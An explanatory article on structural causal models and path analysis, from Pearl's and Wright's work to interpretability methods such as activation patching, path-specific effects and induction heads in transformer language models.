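# Recovering multi-step causal chains from trained neural networks with structural causal models

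## Structural causal models and neural networks

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from its direct causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the framework in the 1990s for subjects like medicine, where people want to predict the effect of changing a treatment. More recently, researchers have applied it to trained neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numerical settings (its weights) until its outputs are good, but nobody chooses the intermediate steps that lead to those outputs. Recovering a causal chain means finding these steps and their order, and checking whether the output depends on them.

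A language model that completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may get there in two steps, first representing Texas as the state containing Dallas and then using that representation to find the capital. Or it may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin that doesn't involve Texas. The output is the same either way. Texas is the *bridge entity*, the unstated middle item of a two-step question, and an SCM gives a precise meaning to the question of whether a representation of it inside the model affects the output.

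### A model with three variables

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use an invented medical example with three variables: a symptom (hypertension), a drug, and survival. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to the disease. The equations amount to this:

- Symptom: 95% of resistant patients have it, and nobody else does.
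- Drug: doctors give it to 90% of patients with the symptom and 10% of patients without.
- Survival: resistant patients all survive on the drug, and 70% of them survive without it. Non-resistant patients all die on the drug, and 30% of them survive without it.

Resistance and the luck behind the percentages are *exogenous* variables, which come from outside the model and have probabilities but no equations. Symptom, drug and survival are *endogenous*, which means the equations determine their values once the exogenous variables have values. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here it contains symptom → drug → survival, plus arrows from resistance to symptom and from resistance to survival. A sequence of arrows from one variable to another is a *path*. Symptom → drug → survival is about the smallest possible multi-step chain, since the symptom affects survival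 only through the drug.

Among observed patients, 74% of those who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. The drug appears to help only because doctors mostly give it to people with the symptom, all of whom are resistant. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged, so giving everyone the drug means replacing the prescription equation with "drug = yes". Survival is then 25%, compared with 40% under "drug = no", so the drug does harm on average. In Pearl's notation, P(survival | drug) is the survival rate among patients observed to take the drug, and P(survival | do(drug)) is the rate when everyone is given it.

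A *counterfactual* concerns a case that has already happened, such as whether the drug would have saved patients who went without it and died. To compute the answer, we keep the exogenous values that fit what happened to these patients, replace the drug equation, and run the model again. About 2% of them would have lived. Of the untreated patients who survived, roughly 90% would have died on the drug. The doctors in the example therefore choose their patients rather well, even though treating everybody would cause many deaths. No trial could measure either percentage, because the same patient can't both take the drug and go without it.

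Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question: association, intervention and counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level are almost always insufficient to answer questions at higher levels. This is a large part of why causal inference is hard in medicine, where researchers have data but no equations. Their chapter also notes that anyone who has the mechanisms themselves, as may happen in molecular biology or Newtonian physics, can calculate any causal quantity. Trained networks meet this condition at least as well as those fields do.

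### How a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. The text first becomes a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model keeps one running vector per token position, the *residual stream*, and passes it through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96). Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, short for multi-layer perceptron, and each part adds its output to the stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer k as two equations:

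h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Here h is the stream. Layers only add to it, so at any depth it equals the original token vectors plus the outputs of all the layers so far, though a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into one score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

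An attention part consists of several *heads* that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector from the stream and compares it with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones. This gives a set of weights that sum to one. The head uses them to average another set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the query's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as moving information from one token to another. It notes that the query and key matrices determine which tokens the information comes from, while a separate pair, the value and output matrices, determines what gets moved. A head usually operates on 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so two heads can easily use different parts of the stream and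 never interact.

The MLP processes each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, multiplying the stream h by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function σ to each resulting number, and multiplying by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the MLP's *neurons*, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Attention heads generally move information between positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts.

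In the Dallas prompt, the model produces its answer at the last token, "is", which comes right after "Dallas". MLPs don't move information between positions, so information about Dallas can reach "is" only through attention heads. No position can affect an earlier one, so nothing computed at "is" can reach the computation at "Dallas".

### The network as an SCM

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues treat a network's compute graph as its causal graph. The input is exogenous, the activations (the values inside the network on a given input) and logits are endogenous, and the layers supply the equations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a toy example with three equations, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input and Y the output. The equations are deterministic, so randomness enters only through the inputs, which a researcher has to choose.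 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore counts the distribution of inputs as part of the SCM, so the same network has two different SCMs when it is studied on arithmetic prompts and on factual questions.

Intervening on a network means changing an internal value during a run. One can remove a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero or an average (*ablation*), or copy in the value from a run on another input (*patching*). *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) demonstrates patching on a transformer that classifies sounds. The researchers ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of the first layer's MLP with the output from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network classified the rain as a vacuum cleaner.

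An experimenter can set any variable in a neural network and rerun the same input as often as necessary with one thing changed, which is far more control than any medical researcher has over a patient. This control makes even counterfactuals easy to compute, because the input contains everything that distinguishes one case from another.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more pessimistic. They apply Pearl's levels to a model's refusals of harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, one may conclude that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, one may conclude that intervening there has an effect under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism. They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for a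 claim about a raw activation, because one can run the prompt again with the activation changed. Their view is much more plausible for a claim like "had the model represented this request as harmful, it would have refused", because somebody must first establish which activations represent harm.

All of a neural network's equations are available, but they explain almost nothing to a person reading them. A post by the Stanford AI Lab calls this something of a paradox, because anyone can step through a network's operations, yet doing so gives no intelligible answer to questions such as whether the model is safe to deploy. Intervening on single neurons doesn't help much by itself. As *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes, it reveals a causal link from each neuron to all the neurons downstream, and so reproduces the architecture, which the engineers knew before training.

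One thing missing is a set of variables that a person can understand. Neurons are poor candidates because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The coordinates of the residual stream are also poor candidates because, as Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that interact with it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The other thing missing is a short account of how the variables affect one another. A list of billions of multiplications is a complete causal explanation of "Austin", but it is too long to be useful.

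### Three places where a chain may run

Papers that apply SCMs to neural networks can mean quite different things by it, because they put the causal variables in different places.

In some methods, the causal variables are the features that go into the network, such as a loan applicant's age and income, and the whole network is a single equation that determines the output. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) uses a causal model of depth 2, in which the features determine the output and don't influence one another. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) makes the same assumption and attributes any correlation between features to unknown outside causes. Such a model can't represent a multi-step chain, which requires some features to cause others, as when education affects income and income affects a credit score. The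 2025 paper acknowledges that its assumption may fail for tabular data like this. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) represents these dependencies by giving the inputs their own structural equations. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) doesn't assume that the causal structure is known, and looks for the causes of the network's output among high-level features rather than pixels.

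In the world, geography and Texan law connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to its capital. If Texas moved its capital to Houston tomorrow, the correct answer would change, but a network that finished training last year would still give the same output. McGrath and colleagues note that treating a network as a causal model is not the same as claiming that the network has formed a causal model of its training data.

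A chain can also run among the network's components. A *component* is any part that takes in a signal and outputs an activation, from a single neuron to a whole layer. In the Dallas case, an MLP at the position of "Dallas" might add a vector to the stream, a head might carry it to the position of "is", and a later MLP might in response add something that raises the logit of "Austin". This route is only an illustration, but experiments on two-step questions have looked for the real ones. A *circuit* is a subgraph of components that supposedly produces a behaviour. Every network that gets the answer right has some route of this kind, but the route consists of vectors and matrices that aren't labelled with concepts such as "Texas".

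A neural network may implement a simpler model with three variables, City, State and Capital, and two equations. The first gives the city's state, and the second gives that state's capital. Like the network, this simpler model is a structural causal model (SCM). *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same notation for symbolic computations and networks, so one can make matching interventions on both and check whether the results agree. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats explaining a computation as a kind of causal explanation, which means finding which variables make a difference to the result and what would have happened if they had been different.

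The Stanford AI Lab's post gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. A simple model that works this way has an intermediate sum of 4 on the input 1, 3, 5 and outputs 9. On 4, 5, 6, its intermediate sum is 9. If that 9 replaces the 4 in the first run, the simple model outputs 14. The test is to make the same swap in the network, at the hidden unit thought to hold the intermediate sum. If the network also outputs 14, that is some evidence for the hypothesis. If the network and the simple model agree under such swaps on all inputs, the intermediate sum is a *causal abstraction* of the hidden unit.

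The same experiment is possible for Dallas. In the simple model, setting State to California while leaving City unchanged makes Capital Sacramento. If some part of the network's activations plays the role of State, then copying that part from a run on a prompt about Oakland should make the network answer "Sacramento" to a question about Dallas. The choice of which part to copy is itself a hypothesis, and more than one simple model may pass this test. A network that had merely stored Dallas and Austin as a pair would still have a route through its components from "Dallas" to "Austin", but no step in its computation would correspond to State, even though Dallas is in Texas.

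## Path analysis: effects as products along a path

A network can have many routes from "Dallas" to "Austin", and we want to know how much each one contributes to the answer. If every equation in a causal model is linear, multiplying the coefficients along a route gives that route's exact contribution. This method is called *path analysis*. The geneticist Sewall Wright developed it between 1918 and 1921, in work on rabbit bones and guinea pigs, and stated its rules more fully in 1934.

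### Wright's guinea pigs

Wright wanted to know how much heredity and environment each contribute to the coat patterns of guinea pigs. He couldn't work this out from correlations alone, because a correlation between two variables combines every causal connection between them. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) explains that Wright began by drawing a diagram of the causes. Arrows labelled h, e and d point to each animal's coat from, respectively, its heredity, the environment it shared with its littermates before birth, and irregularities in its own development.

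These labels are *path coefficients*. Each measures the strength of a single arrow as the number of standard deviations by which the effect changes when the cause changes by one standard deviation and the other causes stay fixed. *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* (2022), a textbook appendix, shows that a path coefficient equals the ordinary regression coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of the cause and divided by that of the effect. When the causes are independent, the square of each coefficient is that cause's share of the variation in the effect, so h² + e² + d² = 1.

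Wright's main rule is that the correlation between two variables equals the sum of the contributions from all the paths connecting them, where each contribution is the product of the coefficients along the path. For example, one path between the coats of two littermates runs from the first animal's coat back through its heredity to the father, then forward through the second animal's heredity to its coat. Mendel's laws fix the coefficients in the middle of this path, and the product is h²/4, where h² is the share of variation due to heredity. The path through the mother adds another h²/4, and the shared environment adds e², for a total of h²/2 + e². A parent and its offspring didn't share a litter, so their correlation is h²/2 if mating is random. Subtracting the parent-offspring correlation from the littermate correlation therefore gives e², and doubling the parent-offspring correlation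 gives h². The remaining variation is d², the share due to irregular development. In a randomly mating stock, Wright attributed 42.2% of the variation to heredity and 57.5% to irregular development, which leaves almost nothing for the shared environment.

The coats of littermates are correlated, but neither affects the other, so dyeing one guinea pig wouldn't change its brother's coat. Wright's rule counts paths that run backward along arrows to a common cause and then forward again. It excludes paths that run forward and then backward, because two causes don't become correlated just by having an effect in common. The *total effect* of X on Y is the change in Y when someone intervenes on X. It is the sum, over the directed paths (those that follow the arrows forward all the way from X to Y), of the product of the coefficients along each path. There are no directed paths between littermates'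 coats, so the total effect of one on the other is zero.

### Niles's objection

The diagram is an assumption, and this was the main complaint of Henry Niles, a critic at Johns Hopkins University. *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis* (Denis and Legerski, 2006) describes his exchange with Wright in 1922 and 1923. Niles accepted the algebra but rejected the idea that anyone could draw up a simple diagram in advance and expect it to represent how the variables really act on one another. Every cause has causes of its own, and Niles saw no logical place to stop before the diagram covered the whole universe. He also followed the statistician Karl Pearson in denying any real difference between causation and correlation.

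Wright replied that he had never made the "preposterous claim" that his method could deduce causes from correlations. It combined correlations with the researcher's existing causal knowledge. If that knowledge was uncertain, the researcher could still use the method to work out what a particular hypothesis implied. Wright also said that in practice one can isolate a part of the universe well enough. Dong thinks Niles had a point here, since Wright couldn't say when such isolation is legitimate. The modern answer is that the outside causes of the variables in the diagram should be statistically independent of one another.

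Niles also gave examples in which the method seemed to produce impossible coefficients, but he had left the arrowheads off his diagrams. Without arrowheads, one can't tell a common cause from a common effect, and so can't tell which paths to count.

The same measurements can lead to very different biological explanations depending on the diagram chosen. *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* gives the example of how a plant's seed weight, height, leaf area and number of leaves influence how many seeds it produces. In one diagram, seed weight directly affects all the other traits. In another, it directly affects only height, which then affects the leaves. Columbia Public Health's *Path Analysis* therefore advises using the method to test a causal model, not to develop one from data, and warns that a good fit doesn't validate the model.

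Even if everyone accepts the diagram, it may have more unknown coefficients than equations to solve for them. Wright, in *Statistical Methods in Biology* (1931), reanalysed data on children's IQ, their parents' IQ and the quality of their homes. An ordinary regression gave home environment a positive coefficient among adopted children and a slightly negative one among children living with their biological parents. Wright added the child's heredity, which nobody had measured, to the diagram. For the children living with their biological parents, he then had five unknown coefficients and only four equations. He got an answer by assuming that homes affect children in much the same way in both groups and borrowing a coefficient from the adoptive families. He noted that he had to borrow the unstandardised coefficient, because standardised coefficients also reflect how the variables vary and correlate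 in a particular group.

In a neural network, the architecture determines the arrows between components, the weights give many of the coefficients, and Niles's regress stops at the prompt. His objection still applies to simplified models like the one with City, State and Capital, because a person has to propose their diagrams.

### Two paths that cancel

Suppose X affects Y along two paths. The path X → A → B → Y has coefficients 0.8, 0.5 and 2.0, and X → C → Y has coefficients −0.4 and 2.0. The coefficients are unstandardised, like the weights of a network, so each gives the change in a variable per unit change in its cause.

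| Path | Product | Contribution to Y |
|---|---|---|
| X → A → B → Y | 0.8 × 0.5 × 2.0 | +0.8 |
| X → C → Y | −0.4 × 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Total effect | | 0 |

If we raise X by 1, A goes up by 0.8 and B by 0.4, which pushes Y up by 0.8. Meanwhile C goes down by 0.4, which pushes Y down by 0.8, so Y doesn't change. An experimenter who changed X and looked only at Y would conclude that X has no effect on it, even though three intermediate variables had changed. If the experimenter held C at its old value and raised X again, Y would rise by 0.8. Two active paths can therefore produce a total effect of zero, which is a problem for methods that infer a causal graph from dependencies between variables.

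### Linear networks

We can do the same calculation by matrix multiplication if we write the example as a network with three layers of weights. The first matrix turns X into A and C, with weights 0.8 and −0.4. The second halves A to give B and leaves C unchanged. The third multiplies B and C by 2 and adds them. Multiplying the first two matrices gives 0.4 for B and −0.4 for C, and multiplying by the third gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

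In general, if a network has weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ and no nonlinear functions, its output is W₃W₂W₁x. By the definition of matrix multiplication, the entry that connects input l to output i is

(W₃W₂W₁)ᵢₗ = Σⱼ Σₖ (W₃)ᵢⱼ (W₂)ⱼₖ (W₁)ₖₗ

Each term in this sum is the product of the weights on one path from input l, through unit k in the first hidden layer and unit j in the second, to output i. The sum includes every such path, so the matrix product is Wright's total effect. With two hidden layers of 100 units each, each entry of the matrix product is a sum over 10,000 paths.

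The multiplied-out matrix describes everything the network does but discards the individual paths. A zero entry could mean that no path connects the input to the output or that thousands of paths cancel, and distinguishing these cases requires looking at the separate matrices.

If two linear layers add to a residual stream, as in a transformer, the product is

(I + W₂)(I + W₁) = I + W₁ + W₂ + W₂W₁

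where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The four terms are the path that skips both layers, the two paths that go through one layer, and the path that goes through both.

### Paths through an attention-only transformer

Elhage and colleagues used this expansion to decompose small transformers that have attention heads but no MLPs. They also left out biases and, for most of the analysis, layer normalisation, a rescaling step.

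With no layers, such a model turns the current token into a vector with an embedding matrix E, then into logits with an unembedding matrix U. The product UE can only represent which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Deeper models also have this *direct path*. In the Dallas prompt it starts from the token "is", so it contains no information about Dallas.

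One layer of attention adds a path for each head. At position i, the logits are

UE tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ U Mʰ E tⱼ

Here tⱼ is the token at position j, Aʰᵢⱼ is the weight that head h at position i gives to position j, and Mʰ is the product of the head's value and output matrices. A head's path starts at an earlier token, moves to the current position with strength Aʰᵢⱼ, and ends at the logits. A head that attends from "is" to "Dallas" and raises the logit of "Austin" would implement a direct association between the two cities, without the intermediate step of Texas.

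Elhage and colleagues call such three-token patterns *skip-trigrams*, and found that they produce characteristic errors. The current token influences where a head attends, but what the head adds to the logits depends only on the token it attends to. A head that helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

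A second layer adds *composed-head* paths, in which a head in layer 2 moves something that a head in layer 1 has already moved:

Σ Aᵍᵢⱼ Aʰⱼₖ U Mᵍ Mʰ E tₖ

The sum runs over every head g in the second layer, every head h in the first, and all positions j and k. Information goes from position k to position j and then to position i. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token together carry information from two tokens back. With 12 heads per layer, a typical number in these models, the expansion has one direct path, 24 single-head paths and 144 composed-head paths, if we don't count different positions separately.

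To find out which paths matter, the researchers first ran the model and recorded its attention patterns. They then ran it again with those patterns fixed and saved each head's output without adding it to the residual stream, so only the direct path affected the logits. On the next run, they added the saved outputs to the stream. The heads had computed these outputs from the bare token vectors, so this run included single-head paths but not composed ones. Further rounds would add longer paths, and the drop in prediction error at each round measures how much the new paths contribute. In the two-layer model they studied, composed-head paths contributed little, and single heads in the second layer appeared to be the most useful terms to study.

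### Induction heads

The interaction between the two layers matters because many of the important second-layer heads were *induction heads*, which depend on a head in the first layer to continue a sequence that has appeared before.

Suppose a story has mentioned "Dursley", which the model receives as two tokens, "Durs" and "ley". Later "Durs" comes up again, and the model has to predict what follows. The computation goes like this:

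1. At the first "ley", a head in layer 1 attends to the previous token and adds information about "Durs" to the stream.
2. A head in layer 2 computes its key for that position from the stream, so the key now indicates that the token before "ley" was "Durs".
3. At the second "Durs", the same layer-2 head computes a query that matches this key. It attends to "ley" and raises the logit of "ley".

This is a two-step chain, but the first head's contribution goes into a key, so it changes where the second head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this *K-composition*. The composed-head paths in the previous formula are *V-composition*, where the first head contributes to the values that the second head moves. In *Q-composition*, it contributes to the query. In the expansion of the logits, an induction head looks like an ordinary single-head path from "ley" to the prediction, because the first head's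 contribution is hidden inside the attention weight A. To see the first head's role, one must also expand the attention score. The score is a query multiplied by a key, so it splits into terms that each combine one path into the query with one path into the key. For an induction head, the important term has the current token on the query side and the previous-token head on the key side.

The evidence for this account is good, at least in small models. The researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually go together would not help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. The weights also fit the account, since the relevant query-key matrices tend to match a token with itself and the value-output matrices tend to copy the token. The researchers later found a software bug that had hidden some of the composition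 in this model. Two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so the real mechanism is somewhat more complicated than the three steps above.

### What freezing the attention patterns assumes

The expansion of the logits is linear only if the attention weights are constants. But the weights depend on the tokens, because a nonlinear function, the *softmax*, computes them from the queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues hold the attention weights at their recorded values, as in the experiment above, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

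In terms of the SCM, freezing is an intervention on all the attention patterns at once. This changes nothing on the original prompt, because every pattern already has its recorded value, but it can change the effect of other interventions. If we replace the first "Durs" with an unrelated token in the frozen model, the induction head still attends to "ley" and predicts it, because the frozen model leaves out the matching step that induction depends on. In the real model, there would be no match, and most of the prediction of "ley" would disappear.

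Freezing attention patterns may be harmless for other chains. If a head at "is" attends to whatever city the prompt mentions, replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" won't change its pattern much, and the frozen model will give roughly the right effect. But one has to check this for each head. The small contribution of composed-head paths in the experiment above was measured with frozen patterns, so it is evidence only about V-composition.

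### MLPs and normalisation

MLPs are a more serious obstacle, and they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The expansion works up to the input of an MLP, because each neuron's input is still a sum over paths from the tokens. It also works from the last MLP's neuron activations onward, because they affect the logits linearly if we ignore normalisation. But each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, so the contributions of separate paths no longer add up to its activation.

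In a nonlinear network, the effect of one path can depend on the others. For example, a neuron might output 0 until its input exceeds 1, and then output the excess. If two paths each bring it an input of 1, either path alone produces an output of 0, but both together produce 1. The first path therefore adds 1 to the output when the second is active and nothing when it isn't, so no fixed coefficient for each path can reproduce these outputs. Any measure of one path's effect in such a network has to specify whether the other paths are active, and at what values.

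Layer normalisation is easier to handle. Each time a layer takes its input from the stream, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by a measure of their spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. Everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring matrices and biases. The division multiplies every path through that point by the same number, so their relative sizes stay the same. But this number depends on the input and the layer, so Elhage and colleagues warn that it isn't easy to compare paths through different sets of layers. The division also makes otherwise unrelated paths affect each other, because removing one large contribution from the stream usually reduces the spread and so enlarges everything that remains.

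## Measuring the effect carried by one path

Wright's product rule gives the effect of a path only in linear models. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) extended the idea to any structural causal model by specifying what values the other paths carry. Several methods for tracing computations inside neural networks apply his definitions, often under other names.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

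Pearl's example is a drug that gives some patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Let X be the drug, M the aspirin and Y recovery. M(x) is the amount of aspirin a patient takes when X = x, and Y(x, m) is the patient's recovery with drug level x and aspirin level m. The reference value x\* means no drug. Four effects of moving from x\* to x are then:

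- Total effect: Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x\*, M(x\*))
- Controlled direct effect: Y(x, m) − Y(x\*, m), where the experimenter chooses m
- Natural direct effect: Y(x, M(x\*)) − Y(x\*, M(x\*))
- Indirect effect: Y(x\*, M(x)) − Y(x\*, M(x\*))

We get the natural direct effect by giving the patient the drug but keeping aspirin at the level he would have taken without the drug. We get the indirect effect by withholding the drug and giving him as much aspirin as he would have taken with the drug. For a population, we average over patients.

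The indirect effect has no controlled version. An experimenter can block the path through aspirin by fixing the aspirin level, but can't block the direct arrow from drug to recovery this way because it has no intermediate variable to fix. Pearl's solution is to let the two arrows out of the drug variable X carry different values of X.

The natural direct effect is useful if, for example, the manufacturer finds a way to remove the headaches and wants to know whether the drug will still work. Fixing everyone's aspirin intake at one level wouldn't answer this, because people also take aspirin for other reasons. Lawyers ask a similar question about hiring. In an American court ruling that Pearl quotes, the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

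A patient might take aspirin only when given the drug, and the drug might work only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect is then zero, because this patient takes no aspirin without the drug. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero. But the drug still cures the patient, so direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Pearl proves that the total effect of going from x\* to x equals the indirect effect of going from x\* to x minus the natural direct effect of going back from x to x\*. In a linear model, reversing the change only reverses the sign of the effect, so the direct and indirect effects do add up to the total.

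### Effects along chosen paths

A cause can also affect an outcome through several indirect paths. In *Path-Specific Effects*, the philosopher Weinberger discusses a well-known case in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis by producing a chemical in the blood and lower it by preventing pregnancy. He defines the effect along one path roughly as how much a change in the cause would change the outcome if only that path transmitted the change. The path through the blood chemical counts as direct only if the diagram omits the chemical.

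Pearl defines a path-specific effect by choosing a set of arrows and modifying every equation in the model so that each variable receives updated values along the chosen arrows and reference values along all the others. The path-specific effect is the total effect of X on Y in this modified model.

For example, suppose z = f(x), w = g(z, x) and y = h(z, w). To measure the effect along X → Z → W → Y, we let the change in x reach z, let the new z reach w, and let the new w reach y. The arrow from X to W still carries x\*, and the arrow from Z to Y still carries the old value z\* = f(x\*). The effect is

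h(z\*, g(f(x), x\*)) − h(z\*, g(z\*, x\*))

If all three functions are linear, the effect along the chosen path is Wright's product of the three coefficients on that path, times the change in x. Holding Z constant would block the chosen path, and letting it vary freely would also send the change along Z → Y. The calculation therefore needs two values of Z at once, the changed value for the chosen path and the original value for Z → Y.

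### The recanting witness

Pearl noted that population data can't determine this effect, even when the variables have no hidden common causes, and he left open which path-specific effects can be determined. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) answered that question and introduced the term *recanting witness* for a variable like Z, which has to behave as if the cause had changed on one path but not on another.

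In one example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches do not. We might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because its direct effect on survival must use its value with AZT, while its effect on antibiotics must use its value without AZT.

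To answer the question, we need to know which patients would have pneumonia both with and without AZT. No trial can tell us, because nobody can be in both groups. The proof by Avin and colleagues relies on a pair of models that, in terms of this example, look like this:

| Type of patient (a third each) | Model 1: without AZT → with AZT | Model 2: without AZT → with AZT |
|---|---|---|
| First | pneumonia → none | pneumonia → pneumonia |
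| Second | none → pneumonia | none → pneumonia |
| Third | none → pneumonia | none → none |

In both models, a third of patients have pneumonia without AZT and two thirds have it with AZT, so any trial of AZT would give the same rates. We assume that patients take antibiotics exactly when they have pneumonia. If everyone gets AZT but takes the antibiotics they would have taken without it, all the pneumonia goes untreated in model 1 but only half of it does in model 2, so survival could differ a great deal.

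The same question can be answered for painkillers because, in this diagram, headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so they never need to take different values on two paths. Avin and colleagues prove that, without hidden common causes, experiments determine a path-specific effect exactly when there is no recanting witness. They note that linear models are an exception. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reformulates the theory so that future randomised trials could test claims about mediation without comparing one patient's outcomes in two incompatible situations. The original and reformulated theories remain closely linked except when there is a recanting witness.

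### Splicing two runs of a network

An experimenter can compute a path-specific effect in a neural network despite a recanting witness, because they can run the network on both prompts and save every internal value.

Suppose an MLP at the position of "Dallas" adds a vector representing Texas to the residual stream, and two heads later use this vector. We want the effect of changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" along the path through the first head only. The MLP's output is a recanting witness, because the first head should receive the version for Oakland and the second head the version for Dallas. We can compute the effect as follows:

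1. Run the network on the Dallas prompt and save all the internal values.
2. Go through the network again in order. Give each component updated values along the chosen arrows and the saved Dallas values along all the others.
3. Compare the resulting logits with those from the Dallas run.

The second step is easy because outputs simply add up in the residual stream. To change what a component receives from one sender, we add the difference between the sender's new and old outputs:

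new input = saved input + (sender's new output − sender's saved output)

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, says this additive structure makes mediation analysis of language models practical.

The result is exact for the two prompts and the chosen arrows. But a spliced run can combine activations in a way that no real prompt would, with one head receiving Texas and another California. The network's equations still determine an output, but that output may be weak evidence of how the network handles ordinary text.

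### Two gates

The threshold neuron from the end of the previous section shows why exact path effects can still mislead. Let a network copy an input x to two units, a and b, and compute

y = max(0, a + b − 1)

When x rises from 0 to 1, so does y, but passing the change along only one path leaves y at 0. If we start with x = 1 and return either path to its value at x = 0, y falls from 1 to 0, so each path seems responsible for the whole effect. The two results differ because the neuron works as an AND gate and needs both inputs.

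The function y = min(1, a + b) works as an OR gate. Again, y rises from 0 to 1 when x does. Either path alone is enough to raise y to 1, so removing just one of them afterwards leaves y at 1.

| | Total effect | Passing the change along a alone, or b alone | Removing a alone, or b alone, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 each | 1 each |
| OR: min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 each | 0 each |

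For the AND gate, the total effect is 1, but the effects of the separate paths add up to either 0 or 2. Pearl's theorem gives the correct total by adding the paths in sequence. The path through b contributes 0 if it goes first and 1 if it goes second, and the same is true of the path through a.

The effect of each path also depends on the starting value of x. If x rises from 0.5 to 1, the AND gate's output again goes from 0 to 1, but now each path alone contributes 0.5, and removing either one afterwards lowers the output by 0.5. The neuron is above its threshold throughout this change, so it behaves linearly and the two paths' effects sum to the total. The OR gate is already at its maximum when x = 0.5, so its total effect over the same range is zero.

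A path effect is meaningful only relative to a specified baseline, changed input, and state of the other paths. As a precaution, it takes little extra work to measure each path twice, once with the other paths at baseline and once with them active. If a path has no effect alone but is essential when the others are active, it probably belongs to something like an AND gate. If it is sufficient alone but dispensable when the others are active, another path can probably substitute for it.

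### Effects between inputs

Some researchers apply these definitions only to a network's inputs and output. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat the network as an SCM and then eliminate the hidden neurons by substituting their equations into one another. This leaves a single equation for each output. They define the causal effect of setting input i to the value α as

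E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

The first term is the average output when input i equals α and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The baseline averages this quantity over all the values input i can take. To avoid running the network on huge numbers of samples, the method approximates this average output from the means and covariances of the inputs and the network's second derivatives.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that averaging avoids a flaw in Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from a baseline. For the function y = ab with baseline (2, 2), Integrated Gradients attributes about 3.5 to a at the point (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100), even though a = 3 in both cases. They call this misleading, but raising a from 2 to 3 does add 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100. Their average describes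 how a matters across the data, not how it mattered in one case. They also accept that their effects needn't add up to the change in output, as one would expect from the two gates.

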